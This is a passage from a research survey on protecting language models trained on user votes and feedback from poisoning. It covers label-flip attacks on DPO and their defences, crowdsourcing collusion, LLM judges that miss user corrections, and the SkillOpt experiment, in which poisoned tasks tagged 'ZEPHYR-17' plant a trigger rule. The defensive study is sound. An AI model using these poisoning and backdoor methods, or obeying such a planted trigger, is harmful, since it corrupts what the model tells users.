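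Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2 Large, a small language model that had to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences and scored the results from 0 to 1. When they randomly flipped 40% of the preferences, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. The correction also raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94 when they trained a separate reward model first.

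### When the flip rate is wrong or close to one half

The correction works like adjusting a poll in which some people ticked the wrong box. Suppose that 80% of voters prefer reply A to reply B, and 10% of the votes are flipped. The recorded share for A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If the developer assumes a flip rate of *a*, training moves the model's share for A toward (0.74 − *a*) / (1 − 2*a*).

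| Assumed flip rate | Preference for A that the model learns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 0.05 | 77% |
| 0.1 (correct) | 80% |
| 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 110% |

If the estimated flip rate is too low, some of the noise remains. If it is too high, it exaggerates the majority's preference and can push the target above 100%. The loss then has no minimum, so training can keep reducing it by making reply B ever less likely.

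Even with the right flip rate, the correction needs much more data as *e* approaches one half. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their bound on the error grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2*e*), so a developer needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2*e*)² times as many preferences as with clean data. That is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.1, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. At 0.5 the labels are random, and the formula divides by zero. The proof of the data requirement covers only log-linear models, which score a reply by a weighted sum of fixed features and learn only the weights.

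Developers seldom know *e*. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that does best on preferences held back from training. When they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a collection of human judgments of chatbot replies published by Anthropic, 0.1 worked best. With that value, robust DPO improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model more than ordinary DPO did. But on a public service, the preferences held back could also include the attacker's.

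### An average rate of 0.1 and a local rate of 1

A targeted attack breaks the assumption that all preferences have the same flip rate. Hillel and colleagues' main experiments on planting false claims used 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. Suppose each example is a pair, all 200 poisoned labels are false and concern one invented animal, and the other 1,800 labels are correct. The average flip rate is then 0.1, but the rate is 1 for questions about the animal and 0 for all others.

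A developer who measured the average perfectly would therefore apply the wrong correction everywhere. On the attacked question, robust DPO multiplies the loss for the false answer by 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the true one. The initial push towards the false answer is 0.625, a quarter stronger than the 0.5 in ordinary DPO. As the model learns to favour the false answer, the push in ordinary DPO fades towards zero, but in robust DPO it never falls below 0.125.

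The formula would work if the developer knew the local rate. With *e* = 1, it reduces to the loss with the labels swapped, which reverses the attacker's votes. But the developer would have to know which question the attacker chose, and could then delete the votes instead. Dropping suspicious users is possible without knowing the question, but only if their records make them identifiable.

### Making implausible votes lose influence

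In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) propose a loss called Hölder-DPO, which gives a preference less influence if the model gives it a very low probability of being right. Statisticians call such a method "redescending" because a data point's influence falls back to zero as the point becomes more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that Hölder-DPO has this property and that ordinary and robust DPO do not.

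Their formula for a flipped label's influence multiplies the ordinary DPO push, 1 − *p*, by *p*<sup>*γ*</sup>, and they usually set *γ* to 2. The table compares the three methods. Only the changes within a column matter, because a developer can scale all the pushes up or down together.

| Model's probability that the label is right | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO, *e* = 0.1 | Hölder-DPO, *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
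| 90% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.081 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.0001 |

Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of flipped labels without any clean data. If the flipped labels have lost their influence, the model fits only the remaining data, and an extra scaling factor in the loss estimates what share of the dataset that is. The developer can then remove the estimated number of flipped pairs, starting with those whose labels have the lowest probability under the model.

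In a film-review test like Chowdhury and colleagues', Hölder-DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO, robust DPO and the other methods tested at every flip rate up to 40%. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to about 20% but too low above that. When 40% of the labels were flipped, it estimated 24%, and 93% of the labels it marked as flipped really were. Setting *γ* to 6 raised the estimate to 41% but lowered the share of marked labels that were really flipped to 83%. A developer who didn't know the true rate would have trouble choosing between the two settings.

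By the method's estimate, about a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's collection were wrong. Removing the suspicious pairs improved the results of every training method tested, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original. In many of the removed pairs, both replies helped with a harmful request. The voters had no good option, so their labels were inconsistent rather than reversed.

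The researchers tested only random flips and the noise already present in real data. Their estimate of the flip rate assumes that a model trained on clean data would assign the flipped labels very low probability. That is reasonable for a film review, but a clean model would not favor either label for a claim about an invented animal. As with KTO, the attacker's labels therefore start with as much influence as anyone's. If no honest vote contradicts them, the model learns the claim and *p* rises, which makes the false labels look more credible than many honest ones.

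### How few flips can be enough

An attacker who can choose which existing preferences to flip may need to flip very few. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who reverses labels in a stored dataset to steer a model towards a target. In tests on human preferences from Reddit, 7 flips among 50 pairs or 10 among 401 were enough in principle to reach the target. In a test with 50 pairs, the paper's algorithms found exactly the right seven. The resulting model's distance from the clean model was about 19 times the typical distance between an attacked model and its target.

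The attacker knew the whole dataset and could reverse other people's labels, which someone who votes on a public service can't do, so these numbers don't mean that ten votes could make a chatbot repeat a chosen lie. The models were also log-linear, and the researchers knew that a small successful attack existed, because they first picked the flips at random and then defined the target as the model those flips would produce.

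The paper also gives a minimum number of flips that an attacker needs to reach any given target. This minimum grows in proportion to how strongly the clean data pull the model away from the target. Honest votes that contradict the attacker therefore raise it, while votes on unrelated questions may barely change it. For some datasets and targets, the researchers can prove that no attack with a given number of flips will succeed.

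### A guarantee against a limited number of flips

In October 2026 the same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, proposed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They assume that the attacker can reverse any *K* labels and may know the defence, and that the developer knows only an upper limit on *K*.

In a log-linear model, flipping a vote changes the gradient by an amount that depends only on *β* and on how much the features of the two replies differ. This amount stays the same throughout training, so the developer can calculate it for each pair in advance, and an attacker can't alter it by reversing the label. The main method, Trim-*K*, removes the *K* pairs with the largest amounts and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

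The trained model is guaranteed to stay within a calculable distance of the one that ordinary DPO would have produced from clean data. The guarantee holds whichever *K* labels the attacker flips and however long training runs, provided that the model is log-linear and training stays within a bounded region. It no longer applies if the attacker flips more labels than the developer allowed for.

Removing pairs can also shift the average push. Suppose that 200 of 2,000 pairs have an impact of 2 and the rest have an impact of 0.2. Without a defence, 200 flips can shift the push by up to 200 × 2 / 2,000 = 0.2. After trimming, the remaining flips can shift it by at most 200 × 0.2 / 1,800, or about 0.02. But removing 200 mostly honest pairs can itself shift the push by up to 0.22, according to the paper's general formula. The guarantee therefore improves on ordinary DPO only if the removed pairs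 would have affected the model in much the same way as the others.

In the main experiments, the researchers flipped 30% of 160,000 preferences from Reddit. They describe this as a severe test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows how far each trained model was from the clean one, where 0 means no difference. "Penalty" means an extra loss term that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

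| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-*K* | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-*K* with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

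Robust DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, although the researchers gave it the correct average flip rate both times. Dr. DPO did almost as badly against targeted flips. It gives less weight to preferences that conflict with the model's current predictions, and once a model has begun to learn from an attacker's votes, those may be the honest preferences. The researchers did not test Hölder-DPO, which might have the same problem.

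Trim-*K* worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with about 28,000 honest ones, and did worse than no defence. Most of the improvement against that attack came from the penalty, and trimming reduced the remaining distance to the clean model by another 9%. WDPO, which is designed for cases where future users differ from past voters, came closest to the clean model under the targeted attack, but it was almost as far from that model when there was no attack.

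A developer who expects few false votes may do better without these defences. In smaller tests on three datasets, the penalty helped against targeted attacks when 20% or 30% of the labels were flipped. When 5% were flipped, every version with a penalty was further from the clean model than ordinary DPO was. On the Reddit data, for example, the distance was 0.030 with the penalty and 0.015 without it.

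The guarantee also doesn't extend to modern language models, in which the effect of a flip changes during training. In a preliminary test on a tiny neural network with 30% of the labels flipped, trimming with a penalty reduced the distance from 0.213 to 0.115. Recalculating the impacts every 500 steps reduced it to 0.106.

In the main experiments, the distances are averages over 5,000 prompts, so a large change in the answer to a single question could go unnoticed. Trimming might also miss an attack like the one by Hillel and colleagues. If a false statement about an invented animal differs from the true one by only a word or two, the two replies may have similar features. The pair would then have a low impact score and stay in the training data.

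## CitySpec and the checking of user feedback against stored knowledge

A training loss that accounts for flipped votes contains no information about the world. If many votes support a false report that the US Federal Reserve has raised interest rates, training can only compare them with other votes and the model's predictions. An operator with a record of the Fed's decisions can look the claim up. Researchers have built such checks mainly for facts that users type in, and rarely for votes.

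### The steps of a credibility check

Suppose a user up-votes a reply which says that the Fed made an emergency rate rise last Tuesday. A full credibility check has four steps:

1. Find the claim that the vote endorses.
2. Look it up in a trusted reference that voters cannot edit, such as the Fed's own list of decisions.
3. Classify the claim as supported, contradicted or not covered.
4. Accept the vote if the claim is supported, and reject it if the claim is contradicted. If the reference doesn't cover the claim, either accept the vote anyway, hold it until better evidence arrives, or give it less weight in training.

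For a down-vote the verdicts are reversed, so a down-vote on a supported claim is the suspicious one.

It can be difficult to tell which claim the feedback is about. A reply may contain ten claims, and the user may have noticed only one or just liked the tone. Some feedback isn't about facts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. They used a language model to decide whether each piece of written feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A bare up-vote gives such a model much less information.

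The classification also depends on how complete the reference is. The Fed's list includes every rate change, so a rise missing from it did not happen, but an animal missing from an encyclopedia may be either invented or too obscure to be included.

### Known-answer questions

An operator can avoid the lookup by asking questions it already has the answers to. *reCAPTCHA* (2008), by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, describes the best-known example, a puzzle that websites gave visitors to keep out automated programs. It showed each visitor two distorted words from scanned books and newspapers, in random order. The system had the answer to only one of them, the "control word". If the visitor typed the control word correctly, the system counted the other answer as a vote on the unknown word.

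reCAPTCHA counted each person's answer as one vote and the guesses of two text-recognition programs as half a vote each. It accepted an answer once it had at least 2.5 votes, so two people who agreed with one of the programs were enough. About 68% of words needed only two people. On 50 old *New York Times* articles, reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of the words right, compared with 83.5% for a standard text-recognition program.

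The answers to the control words came from earlier visitors, so they were not a fully independent reference. An unknown word became a control word if the first three people gave the same answer and neither program agreed with them. Von Ahn and colleagues called it infeasible for an attacker to corrupt the system with bogus answers, because the attacker's program would have to guess three control words from a list of more than 100,000, with a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>.

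That calculation doesn't cover people who read the control word correctly and then lie about the other one. Suppose 10% of answers come from colluders who all type the same wrong word, everyone else is right, and both programs have made unrelated mistakes. The first answer to get three human votes wins, so the colluders' answer wins about 0.9% of the time, or about 16% if they supply 30% of the answers.

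The control words in reCAPTCHA tested whether voters were human but not whether they were voting honestly. In 2009 people passed this test in large numbers to manipulate *Time* magazine's online poll on the world's most influential person. Willison (2009), in *29th April 2009*, noted that *Time* added reCAPTCHA halfway through the voting. 4chan users responded with an interface that let each person submit up to 30 votes a minute. According to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), the first letters of the top 21 names spelled "Marblecake, also the game".

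Known-answer questions can also measure what a person knows. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2015), in *Quizz*, tested this with more than ten thousand users, who took short quizzes on specific topics. The system estimated each user's competence from the questions with known answers, and used competent users' answers to help settle the rest.

This works only if people can't tell which questions are tests. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, show that colluding workers can identify them because the set of known-answer questions is limited. Suppose an operator has 100 test questions and 100,000 ordinary ones, and gives each worker 5 random test questions and 45 random ordinary ones. If 20 colluders compare their lists, an average of about three of each worker's test questions will also appear on someone else's list, but only 0.4 of their ordinary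 ones will. The colluders can then answer the repeated questions correctly and lie on the rest.

The timing of the tests matters too, since someone who passes at the start may stop trying later. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* found that testing people both at the start and at regular intervals maintained label quality better than doing either alone.

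Cai and Li point out that known-answer questions don't suit ordinary chatbot use, because the operator can't control what users ask. A chatbot could still show users an occasional test question, but a correct answer would be weak evidence that their votes on other subjects are reliable. To check those votes, the operator has to assess whatever claims come up in users' conversations.

### How CitySpec learns from its users

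A city might want to keep trucks off a main road during the evening rush hour and use software to detect violations. The software needs the rule in a formal notation, which few officials can write. Chen, Li and colleagues built an assistant that translates such rules from English into this notation (*CitySpec with Shield*, 2023).

CitySpec looks for five kinds of information in a rule: what it measures, what that measurement applies to, the place, the time and the limit. If a user writes that there should be fewer than ten taxis between 7 and 8 am, CitySpec notices that the place is missing and asks for it. The user might reply "within 200 meters of all the schools". CitySpec learns from such answers so that it doesn't have to ask about the same phrases again:

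1. A "shield" tests the answer for signs of malicious wording and rejects it if it looks suspicious.
2. CitySpec stores the remaining answers temporarily and reuses them during the same user's session. This is its short-term learning.
3. From time to time, a "validation function" predicts which of the five categories each stored phrase belongs to. It rejects the phrase if the prediction differs from the user's category or is too uncertain.
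4. CitySpec adds the remaining phrases to its permanent vocabulary and retrains on them. This is its long-term learning.

A version trained without any vocabulary from Seattle translated 48% of test requirements entirely correctly. After it learned the Seattle phrases that had passed validation, it got 85% right.

The shield has two filters. One uses a language model trained on more than 1,500 real city requirements to suggest the expected wording. If a small spelling correction would turn the user's phrase into the expected one, as with "m0rninGs", the filter treats the phrase as malicious. The other filter converts the phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network then classifies the phrase as legitimate or not.

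CitySpec checks phrases users supply, not up-votes, and it doesn't check whether they are true. The validation function can confirm that "within 100 meters of the Vanderbilt campus" is a place, but not that the rule applies there. Chen and colleagues give the example of a trucking company trying to get around the rush-hour ban by corrupting the system's knowledge of places or times. If the company supplied a real street name that was wrong for the rule, neither check would be likely to reject it.

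Users also have some influence over CitySpec's stored knowledge. The validation function trains on the permanent vocabulary, which grows as the function accepts new phrases, so a malicious phrase that gets through can make the function worse at rejecting the next one.

### Attacks with and without the shield

Tested on its own, the validation function rejected all 2,000 random strings of letters and symbols. It accepted 91% of Nashville's street names, 92% of other phrases from the city's requirements and 95% of numbers with units, and wrongly rejected the rest.

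Chen and colleagues then tested the function against 12 published methods for fooling language software. Each method slightly altered a genuine phrase to make the function predict a different category. The attackers could query the function as often as they liked. Two methods never worked. The table shows the success rates of the six most effective.

| Attack | What it changes | No shield | Spelling filter only | Meaning filter only | Both filters |
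|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | Words | 94% | 61% | 8% | 4% |
| TextFooler | Words | 90% | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Pruthi's | Letters | 86% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 83% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PWWS | Words | 73% | 34% | 4% | 2% |
| PSO | Words | 70% | 31% | 3% | 2% |

The meaning filter was the main defense against attacks that replaced whole words, but on its own it also rejected 31% of legitimate phrases in one of the five categories. Together, the two filters rejected an average of 3% of legitimate phrases across the categories. Adding a filter can't by itself make a system reject fewer phrases, so the researchers presumably adjusted the meaning filter once it no longer had to catch misspellings.

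These results probably overstate the protection. The researchers created the attacks against the validation function and only then passed them through the shield, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to it. A determined user might do better by probing the shield, much as Sun and colleagues' attacker probed a code assistant with harmless edits to discover its rules. Some of the "attacks" were ordinary rewordings, such as "building and demolition" for "construction and demolition". An honest official might write the same thing, and rejecting it would slow down learning.

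In one test, 18 participants made up both malicious and harmless answers. CitySpec rejected 116 of the 147 malicious ones, or 79%. The researchers also report a rate of 87%, which leaves out two kinds of attack that usually got through. One replaced words with others that sound the same, such as "plain ticket" for "plane ticket", and succeeded in 9 of 11 attempts. The other supplied absurd quantities, such as a noise level of 7,000 decibels at a private home, and succeeded in all three attempts.

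CitySpec rejected none of the 25 harmless answers, but with so few, the true rate of false rejections could be as high as about 11%. The absurd quantities it missed are a more serious problem, because they were properly written and belonged to the right category. Only a reference with realistic limits for each quantity would have exposed them.

Another assistant, *Curious Cat*, comes closer to checking facts. It asks people questions on their phones and tests whether their answers are consistent with an existing knowledge base. This test can catch an answer that conflicts with a stored fact, but it may miss a false answer about something the knowledge base doesn't cover.

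### Waiting for other users to confirm a fact

When the stored knowledge has no answer, a system can ask more people. Liu and Mazumder (2020) propose this in *Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems* for chatbots that learn facts and commands from conversation. The chatbot puts each new item in a store of unverified knowledge and asks other users about it when a related subject comes up. Once *K* different users, chosen at random, have confirmed the item, the chatbot treats it as trustworthy and learns it.

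This defence relies on more voters instead of an independent source. Liu and Mazumder don't say what should happen when some users confirm an item and others deny it. If denials don't count, a false claim will be accepted once the chatbot has asked *K* people who believe it or are willing to lie. If a single denial rejects an item, its chance of acceptance is the share of users who would confirm it, raised to the power *K*.

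| Claim | Users who would confirm it | Accepted with *K* = 3 | Accepted with *K* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim that only attackers support | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Popular misconception | 70% | 34% | 17% |
| Well-known fact | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| Obscure fact that most users doubt | 30% | 3% | 0.2% |

With the stricter rule, a small group of attackers has almost no chance of succeeding, because it can't choose who will be asked. But an attacker whose fake accounts make up 70% of users would succeed as often as a popular misconception. The method also accepts the misconception far more often than the obscure fact, and a larger *K* widens the relative gap. Checking both claims against a reference book could settle them correctly if the book covered them.

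Liu and Mazumder accept that some wrong knowledge will get in anyway, and list correcting stored errors as a separate problem. Errors are easier to correct in a chatbot that keeps its facts in a database than in one that learned them through training. An operator can delete a database entry, but a trained model has no single place where the false claim is stored.

### Checking votes against later measurements

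Most methods that check the votes themselves use another model as the judge. Williams and colleagues, for example, used a filter that looked for harmful behavior but did not check facts. Such judges can also miss good feedback.

In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) check people's preferences against official data. In one example, a navigation app asks drivers which of two statements about a road is right, such as "traffic is congested" or "traffic is clear". Each driver reports a probability, and the app uses a weighted average of the reports for Direct Preference Optimization.

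The official data arrive later. In California, for instance, the state transport department collects measurements from nearly 40,000 detectors in the road surface. The app compares each driver's reports with what actually happened and updates the driver's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − *α* × average squared error).

If the road was congested, a driver who gave congestion a probability of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04. If it was clear, the squared error is 0.8², or 0.64. The number *α* sets how quickly inaccurate drivers lose influence.

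The formula matters because drivers may exaggerate to gain influence. Suppose the app gave a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 for anything worse. A driver who thinks congestion is 60% likely can expect a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from reporting 60%, but 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from reporting 80%. With squared error, the honest report is best. Its expected error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, compared with 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28 for reporting 80%.

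Hao and Duan prove that the app's average squared error will exceed that of the most accurate driver by at most

3 √(ln *N* / (2*T*)),

where *N* is the number of drivers and *T* is the number of rounds. With 50 drivers and 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 0.04. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem about a single trusted rater also brings in outside information, but only to choose between a set of answers and its opposite. Here the official data test every driver on every question.

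Mistakes in the official data weaken the guarantee. If the data are wrong with probability *ε*, the limit on the average excess error rises by 2*ε*. An error rate of 1% adds 0.02, and one of 5% adds 0.10. More rounds shrink the original limit towards zero but don't reduce this addition. At an error rate of 12.5%, the addition is 0.25, which equals the squared error of answering "50%" to every question. If the best driver is always right, the guaranteed limit is then no better than the error from always answering "50%".

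Errors in the data also give drivers a reason to adjust their reports. If the data are wrong 10% of the time, a driver who is 90% sure of congestion should expect the data to show it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so reporting 82% minimizes the expected error. Hao and Duan prove that this adjustment never exceeds *ε*.

The proof assumes that mistakes in the official data are independent of what drivers report. An attacker who knew that a road's detector was broken could lie only about that road. The data would be wrong far more often than average on those questions, and checking reports against it might even reward the lie.

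The method is also designed for people who want influence or payment, not for someone who wants to plant a single false claim. In one of Hao and Duan's simulations, with 5 workers and 20 questions in each of 500 rounds, their formula for *α* gives about 0.054. A worker who answered 19 questions perfectly and gave one false answer with complete confidence would lose only 0.054/20, or about 0.3%, of their weight. By the end of the simulation, the most accurate worker had more than 90% of the total weight. An attacker in that position could decide almost any single answer while losing very little weight.

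Most votes on chatbots can't be checked this way. Road detectors will eventually show whether there was a traffic jam, but there is no official measurement of how good a poem was or how wise a piece of advice was.

### How many bad votes a filter leaves

Suppose an operator receives 900 honest votes and 100 malicious ones, and a credibility check rejects 90% of the malicious votes and 10% of the honest ones. That leaves 810 honest votes and 10 malicious ones, so the malicious share falls from 10% to 1.2%. Half of the 180 rejected votes were honest, but the operator would probably consider this a good trade-off.

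Now suppose the attacker chooses claims that the reference doesn't cover, and the operator accepts votes on such claims. All 100 malicious votes get through, while the check still rejects 90 honest ones. The malicious share of accepted votes rises to 100/910, or 11%, which is worse than the 10% the operator would have had without the check.

The result depends on what the operator does with claims that aren't covered. Suppose 300 of the 810 remaining honest votes are also about such claims.

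| Votes on claims that aren't covered | Honest votes used | Malicious votes used | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 810 | 100 | 11% |
| Count as a quarter of a vote | 585 | 25 | 4.1% |
| Hold | 510 | 0 | 0% |

Holding these votes stops the attack but also removes a third of the honest votes. Those may be the most useful, since they concern subjects the reference doesn't explain.

Giving the votes less weight doesn't help if only the attacker has voted on a claim, as with Hillel and colleagues' invented animals. The attacker can also make up for the lower weight by casting 400 votes instead of 100.

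An operator could instead hold votes only when many of them support the same claim that the stored knowledge doesn't cover, and have a person investigate that claim. The 300 honest votes are probably spread over many subjects, so most of them would pass. The attacker would have to keep the votes on each claim below the limit to avoid the check, so it would protect the model only if the limit were lower than the number of votes needed to teach the model something false.

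## When the checker knows less than the user or can itself be misled

An operator who has no database covering a claim can use a language model to check it. The model will produce a judgment on almost any claim, even when the user knows more about the subject. The people who cast the votes may also be able to edit other references, such as test answers and web pages.

### Corrections that a judge fails to recognize

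In September 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how well a strong model recognizes an improvement that came from a user. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model then damaged each answer in four ways, producing 2,000 faulty answers:

- It swapped a cause and its effect.
- It left out an essential detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every account.
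- It replaced a name, number or software library with a similar but wrong one.
- It reversed a piece of logic, for example by changing "true" to "false".

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each answer twice, once with a simulated user's correction and once without. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 pieces of criticism from real conversations. An automatic evaluator that could see the criticism judged whether each revision addressed it.

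Gemini fixed 86% of the planted errors on its own and 96% with the correction. Qwen3's rate rose from under half to about 80%. In the real conversations, feedback raised the share of resolved problems from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The table covers only the cases where Gemini found that the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

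| Errors and reviser | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer | Judge preferred the unfixed answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3 | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3 | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

In the real conversations that Gemini revised, the judge chose the unfixed answer almost twice as often as the fixed one. An operator who relied on these verdicts would conclude that the users' feedback had made the answers worse.

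### Why a model misses the correction too

The judge has to detect the error in the original answer to prefer the corrected one. A model that missed the error when revising the answer will often miss it again when comparing the two versions, and will then choose on other grounds, such as style. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback contained relatively more changes of tone and formatting, and that the judge tended to favor these.

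One test of this explanation had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3's revisions of the planted errors. Gemini 3 Flash chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could repair the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed feedback. When Qwen3 judged its own revisions, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This also helps explain the table. Errors that were too hard for Qwen3 were often easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but errors that were too hard for Gemini 3 Flash were more often also hard for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

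The judge may have missed planted errors partly because two full revisions differ in many other ways. When it compared an original answer with a damaged copy that was otherwise almost identical, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It could therefore usually detect the error, so lack of knowledge is probably not the whole explanation.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the evaluator agreed with humans on whether a revision had fixed the problem. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. The rates of 70% and 89% and the finding that the judge was right in only 34% of cases all depend on the evaluator's decisions. Real users can also be mistaken, and the evaluator mainly checked whether the revision did what the user wanted,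 so some of the judge's apparent errors may have been correct refusals to follow bad advice.

### From written criticism to votes

Most of the feedback in this study was written criticism, which can specify what a model should change. The researchers left out positive feedback, so they did not test up-votes. The closest thing to a down-vote was a simulated reply such as "Wrong" or "Nope". In a smaller test, such replies raised the share of repaired answers by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen3, compared with 9 and 32 for a full correction. When the error was a swapped cause and effect, Gemini repaired 80% of the answers after a bare "wrong", down from 85% with no feedback. The models only revised answers and were not trained on the feedback.

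Even so, the results suggest how a credibility check on votes could go wrong. Suppose an operator accepts a down-vote only if a language model also finds a fault in the answer. Gemini could repair 86% of the planted errors unaided, so it would probably accept most down-votes on those answers, but it would learn little from them. In 205 of the 2,000 cases, about 10%, it repaired the answer only when given the correction. The check would be most likely to reject down-votes on these answers, from which the model has the most to learn. The overall rate of false rejection could still look low.

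An up-vote for a correct answer could also be discarded if the model rated that answer as false. When the model's rating conflicts with the vote of a user who has a good record, it is therefore better to look for outside evidence than to discard the vote.

### What the model falls back on

When a check rejects new information, the model has to rely on what it has already learned. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences for models that use search tools. The experiments used search results, not votes, but the models similarly had to accept or reject the information they received.

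The models answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages. The researchers kept the instructions and the search tool the same and changed only what the searches returned. The table shows the models' F1 scores, out of 100.

| Model | No evidence | Correct evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 39.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 65.8 | 2.8 |

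All three models did worse with misleading evidence than with none. Their scores fell much less when only the first search was misleading and later searches returned correct pages. Qwen scored 39.1 in that case.

Zhang and colleagues then added a simple check. The system ran each search twice and accepted the output only if the two results overlapped by at least half. Otherwise, the model received a message that the search had found nothing. In tests with Qwen, the check never accepted a misleading result. Yet when 70% of results were misleading, it raised Qwen's F1 score by only 5.9 points and lowered Llama's by 4.8. Llama's score fell because the model could answer almost nothing without evidence.

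The check also rejected many correct results. If only 30% of results are correct, two searches will both return a correct one just 9% of the time. The check accepted 8% of results at that accuracy, so it probably rejected more than two thirds of the correct ones.

The researchers divided the questions into 73 that Qwen could answer from memory and 227 that it could not. With 70% of results misleading, the check raised the success rate by 27 percentage points on the first group and lowered it by 1 point on the second. When they divided the questions in other ways or changed the share of misleading results, the effect on unfamiliar questions was always between zero and a loss of 8 points. Most of these losses were small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence that the check does harm is weak. The check clearly helped most on questions the model could already answer.

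An operator who tests a vote filter only on well-known facts may overestimate its value, because a model that ignores all the votes would also do well on those questions. A fairer test would include questions that the model gets wrong on its own, and compare a model that learns from the filtered votes with one that learns from no votes.

### When attackers supply the test answers

Some systems check new lessons by testing whether they improve performance on a separate set of tasks. This works only if attackers can't influence the test. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, studied this problem in SkillOpt, a program that improves a language model's performance by editing a file of written instructions, called a Skill, without retraining the model. SkillOpt works as follows:

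1. The model attempts some training tasks, and SkillOpt scores its answers against reference answers.
2. A language model examines the failures and proposes changes to the instructions.
3. SkillOpt combines and ranks the proposals and adds the best few to a new version of the file.
4. It adopts the new version only if it scores higher than the current one on a separate set of validation tasks.

The simulated attacker could contribute tasks and reference answers but could not directly change the model, SkillOpt or the instructions. The poisoned questions contained the tag "ZEPHYR-17" and had the reference answer "ZEPHYR VERIFIED". The attacker wanted SkillOpt to write a rule that the model should give this answer whenever a question contained the tag.

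In one experiment, 10 of the 100 training tasks were poisoned. When all 100 validation tasks were clean, SkillOpt repeatedly drafted instructions containing the exact rule but never adopted them. When 5, 10 or 20 of the validation tasks were poisoned, it adopted the rule and kept it. The researchers ran each version only once, so these results don't establish how many tasks an attacker must poison.

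With 10 poisoned tasks among the 100 used for validation, the new instructions scored 77 and the old ones 70. The new instructions passed all 10 poisoned tasks and 67 of the 90 clean ones. If the old instructions produced none of the attacker's answers, they passed 70 clean tasks, and the poisoned tasks would have led SkillOpt to replace them with instructions that did worse on genuine questions.

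But clean validation data did not always stop the attack. With 400 training tasks, 30% of them poisoned, the rule remained after clean validation in all three runs. The model then gave the attacker's answer to all 200 test questions with the tag and to none of the 200 without it. In the one run compared with an unpoisoned run, accuracy on ordinary questions was 84.5%, only one percentage point lower than in the unpoisoned run.

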